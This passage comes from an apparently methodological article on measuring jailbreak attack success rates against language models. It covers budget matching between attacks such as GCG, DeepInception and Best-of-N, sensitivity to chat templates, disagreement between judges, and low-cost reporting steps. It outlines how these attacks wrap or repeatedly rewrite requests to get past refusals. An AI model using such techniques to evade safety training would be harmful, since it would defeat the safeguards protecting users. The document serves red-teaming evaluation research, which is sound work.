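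Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability.

### Equal budgets and the baseline to beat

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much an unequal budget can distort a comparison. It tested two attacks on Vicuna with 50 requests. DeepInception, which sets the request inside a fictional story, was allowed one response per request and had an ASR of 32%. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was allowed up to 25 and had an ASR of 64%. When both were allowed at most five responses per request, DeepInception's ASR rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The lower limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole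 reversal.

Attacks that sample the same number of responses can still differ in total effort. The rewriting attack also uses the model to write each new version and to check for refusals, and GCG runs a long search before its first response. *AdversariaLLM* tracks the number of model passes, the elapsed time and the arithmetic operations, because attacks can rank differently on each. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. If both differ, the comparison means little unless one attack is better on every measure.

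The right budget to match depends on the attacker. For someone who reaches the model through a company's interface, the relevant budget is the number of responses, so a new attack with K attempts has to beat the bare request sent K times. That can be hard, since bare requests reached an any-of-50 ASR of 0.83 in one test. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline because it also makes small random changes to each request.

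An attacker who holds the weights could use the search's compute to sample more responses to the bare request instead. According to the sampling study, 500 GCG steps take as much compute as sampling about 46,000 responses per prompt. Few teams will sample that many, but a baseline curve up to several hundred responses would show whether the bare request's success rate is approaching the attack's.

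Attack settings need the same treatment as checkpoints. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran two families of attacks in many configurations against three models. The ASR of the best configuration (best-single ASR) was 18 to 33 points lower than the share of prompts that at least one configuration broke (any-of-K ASR). A team that has tried several configurations can report both figures, along with the spread, without running more attacks.

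### Small implementation changes

Teams that follow the same protocol can get different results from the same attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests and counted a request as a success if the attack succeeded at any step. They then varied details that papers often leave out, using only choices a researcher might make in good faith.

| Chat template | Filter for unusable candidate texts | Number format of the weights | ASR |
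|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | Standard GCG software | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Leaving out the system message, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text, lowered the ASR to 47%. That is 24 points below the next-lowest version, far too large a gap to be due to chance. The differences among the other five versions are less certain. If all five had the same true ASR and independent errors, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 10 points on average, and the observed difference was 14. Because the team used the same 100 requests each time, chance should account for less than 10 points, so some of the difference is probably real.

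The paper describes the 8-bit model's ASR as 14 points lower, but the version it is compared with uses a different template. When both use the same template, the difference is 6 points.

When a new attack beats a published GCG result by 8 points, the difference may therefore come from the template. Researchers should rerun GCG in their own setup instead of copying its ASR from another paper, and publish the template, system message, filter and number format along with the code.

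### Published guidelines and their critics

Chouldechova and colleagues end with four recommendations: define what is measured, compare only matching estimands, check that the test prompts are really harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack. The check on prompts is easy to overlook. In the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, but Chouldechova's group found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high ASR on such a category is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

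Beyer and colleagues want every paper to report results from several popular judges, and to check about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. They compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on 5.3 million responses from 10 attacks and 25 models. The gap between the two judges varied widely, by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 across models. The comparison has no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate. The 100 hand-checked examples should come from the responses that the judge accepted after selection, not from a random sample of all responses.

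The same critique recommends sampling responses at realistic settings instead of greedy decoding, which its own experiments mostly use. It also recommends that reviewers reject papers that ignore good practice and that conferences write mandatory rules for each subfield.

Kaur's template for reporting a null result has 22 fields, including the number of trials, the correlation between related prompts and the attack's success rate on a positive control. Kaur says that laboratories already have the data to fill in every field. This seems optimistic, since Kaur also says that the attack's success rate against safe models is hard to estimate. Filling in only the trial unit, number of trials, number of successes and upper limit would improve most reports.

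Beyer's team also considers the counterargument that the field can make progress with imperfect judges. Language is ambiguous, so no judge may ever be fully objective, and researchers keep building better ones. Machine learning has also progressed despite poor measurements before. Image generators improved quickly even though researchers had long criticised the standard scores for them. This is a fair point about large improvements, which show up even on a bad scale, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether an attack breaks 20% or 50% of requests.

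### When the worst case is the question

Real attackers pick their best text and try as often as they can, so the maximum is the right number to report for an any-of-K ASR, provided that the successes are real and the report states K.

But an attacker gains nothing when a judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one. On model B in the invented example, the any-of-50 ASR of 28% is twice the rate that human readers could confirm. The objection also doesn't justify reporting the highest score among universal checkpoints, because that score is partly luck, and an attacker who reuses the winning text can't count on the same luck.

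The measured maximum isn't the true worst case, because a better search might break more prompts. The evaluator should present confirmed successes as a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

Some security questions can be answered without an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an existence proof, where one real example shows that a model can produce a harmful output. A team with that aim can search however it likes and let any judge pick the candidate, as long as a person reads the result. It needs the full protocol only if it also claims that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger.

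### The cheapest steps

Most of the protocol adds little to the cost of running an attack. Cost is the other common objection, because attacks already take a lot of computing and an academic team may struggle to pay for one run.

| Step | Extra cost | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| State K, the selection rule and both judges | A few sentences | Comparisons of different estimands |
| Save every response | About 100 MB for 50,000 responses | Results that nobody can recompute |
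| Read an accepted response for each prompt | Under an hour for 52 prompts | False successes |
| Draw ten new responses per prompt | 1,000 responses for 100 prompts | Lucky responses |
| Send bare requests with K = 50 | 5,000 responses for 100 prompts | Credit for attempts that belongs to K |
| Set prompts aside for a final test | No extra search, but wider intervals | Fit to the selection prompts |
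| Cross-validate in five rounds | About 100 hours on one processor | Too few prompts for a separate test |
| Repeat the attack with new seeds | One full search per seed | Luck in the search |

The 5,000 bare requests take about as much computing as 54 steps of GCG, while a per-prompt attack on 100 prompts runs 50,000 steps. In the invented example, all 64,000 test responses take about 3% as much computing as the search, and still less than 10% if the judge is twice the size of the target model. Human reading would be the larger burden there, taking up to 33 hours, but a team could read fewer responses and accept a wider interval.

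Of the steps that take little effort, stating K and reading the accepted responses are the most useful. For a universal attack, the next step is a final test on held-out prompts, which also removes the need for fresh responses on the old prompts. A team can put off repeating the search until it claims that its method is better than another by a few points.

A team can also avoid testing large values of K by extrapolating the curve, as Feng and colleagues did from 100 attempts to 1,000. But the extrapolation predicts the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly accepts one harmless response in a thousand, those mistakes will keep the fitted curve rising, so the team should check the accepted responses before extrapolating.

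Per-prompt attacks take a long time to run on large benchmarks. At twenty minutes per prompt, GCG needs about 107 hours for 320 prompts. A team with time for only 50 prompts can still show that a model is vulnerable, because 40 confirmed successes would give an interval from 66% to 90% for the success rate.
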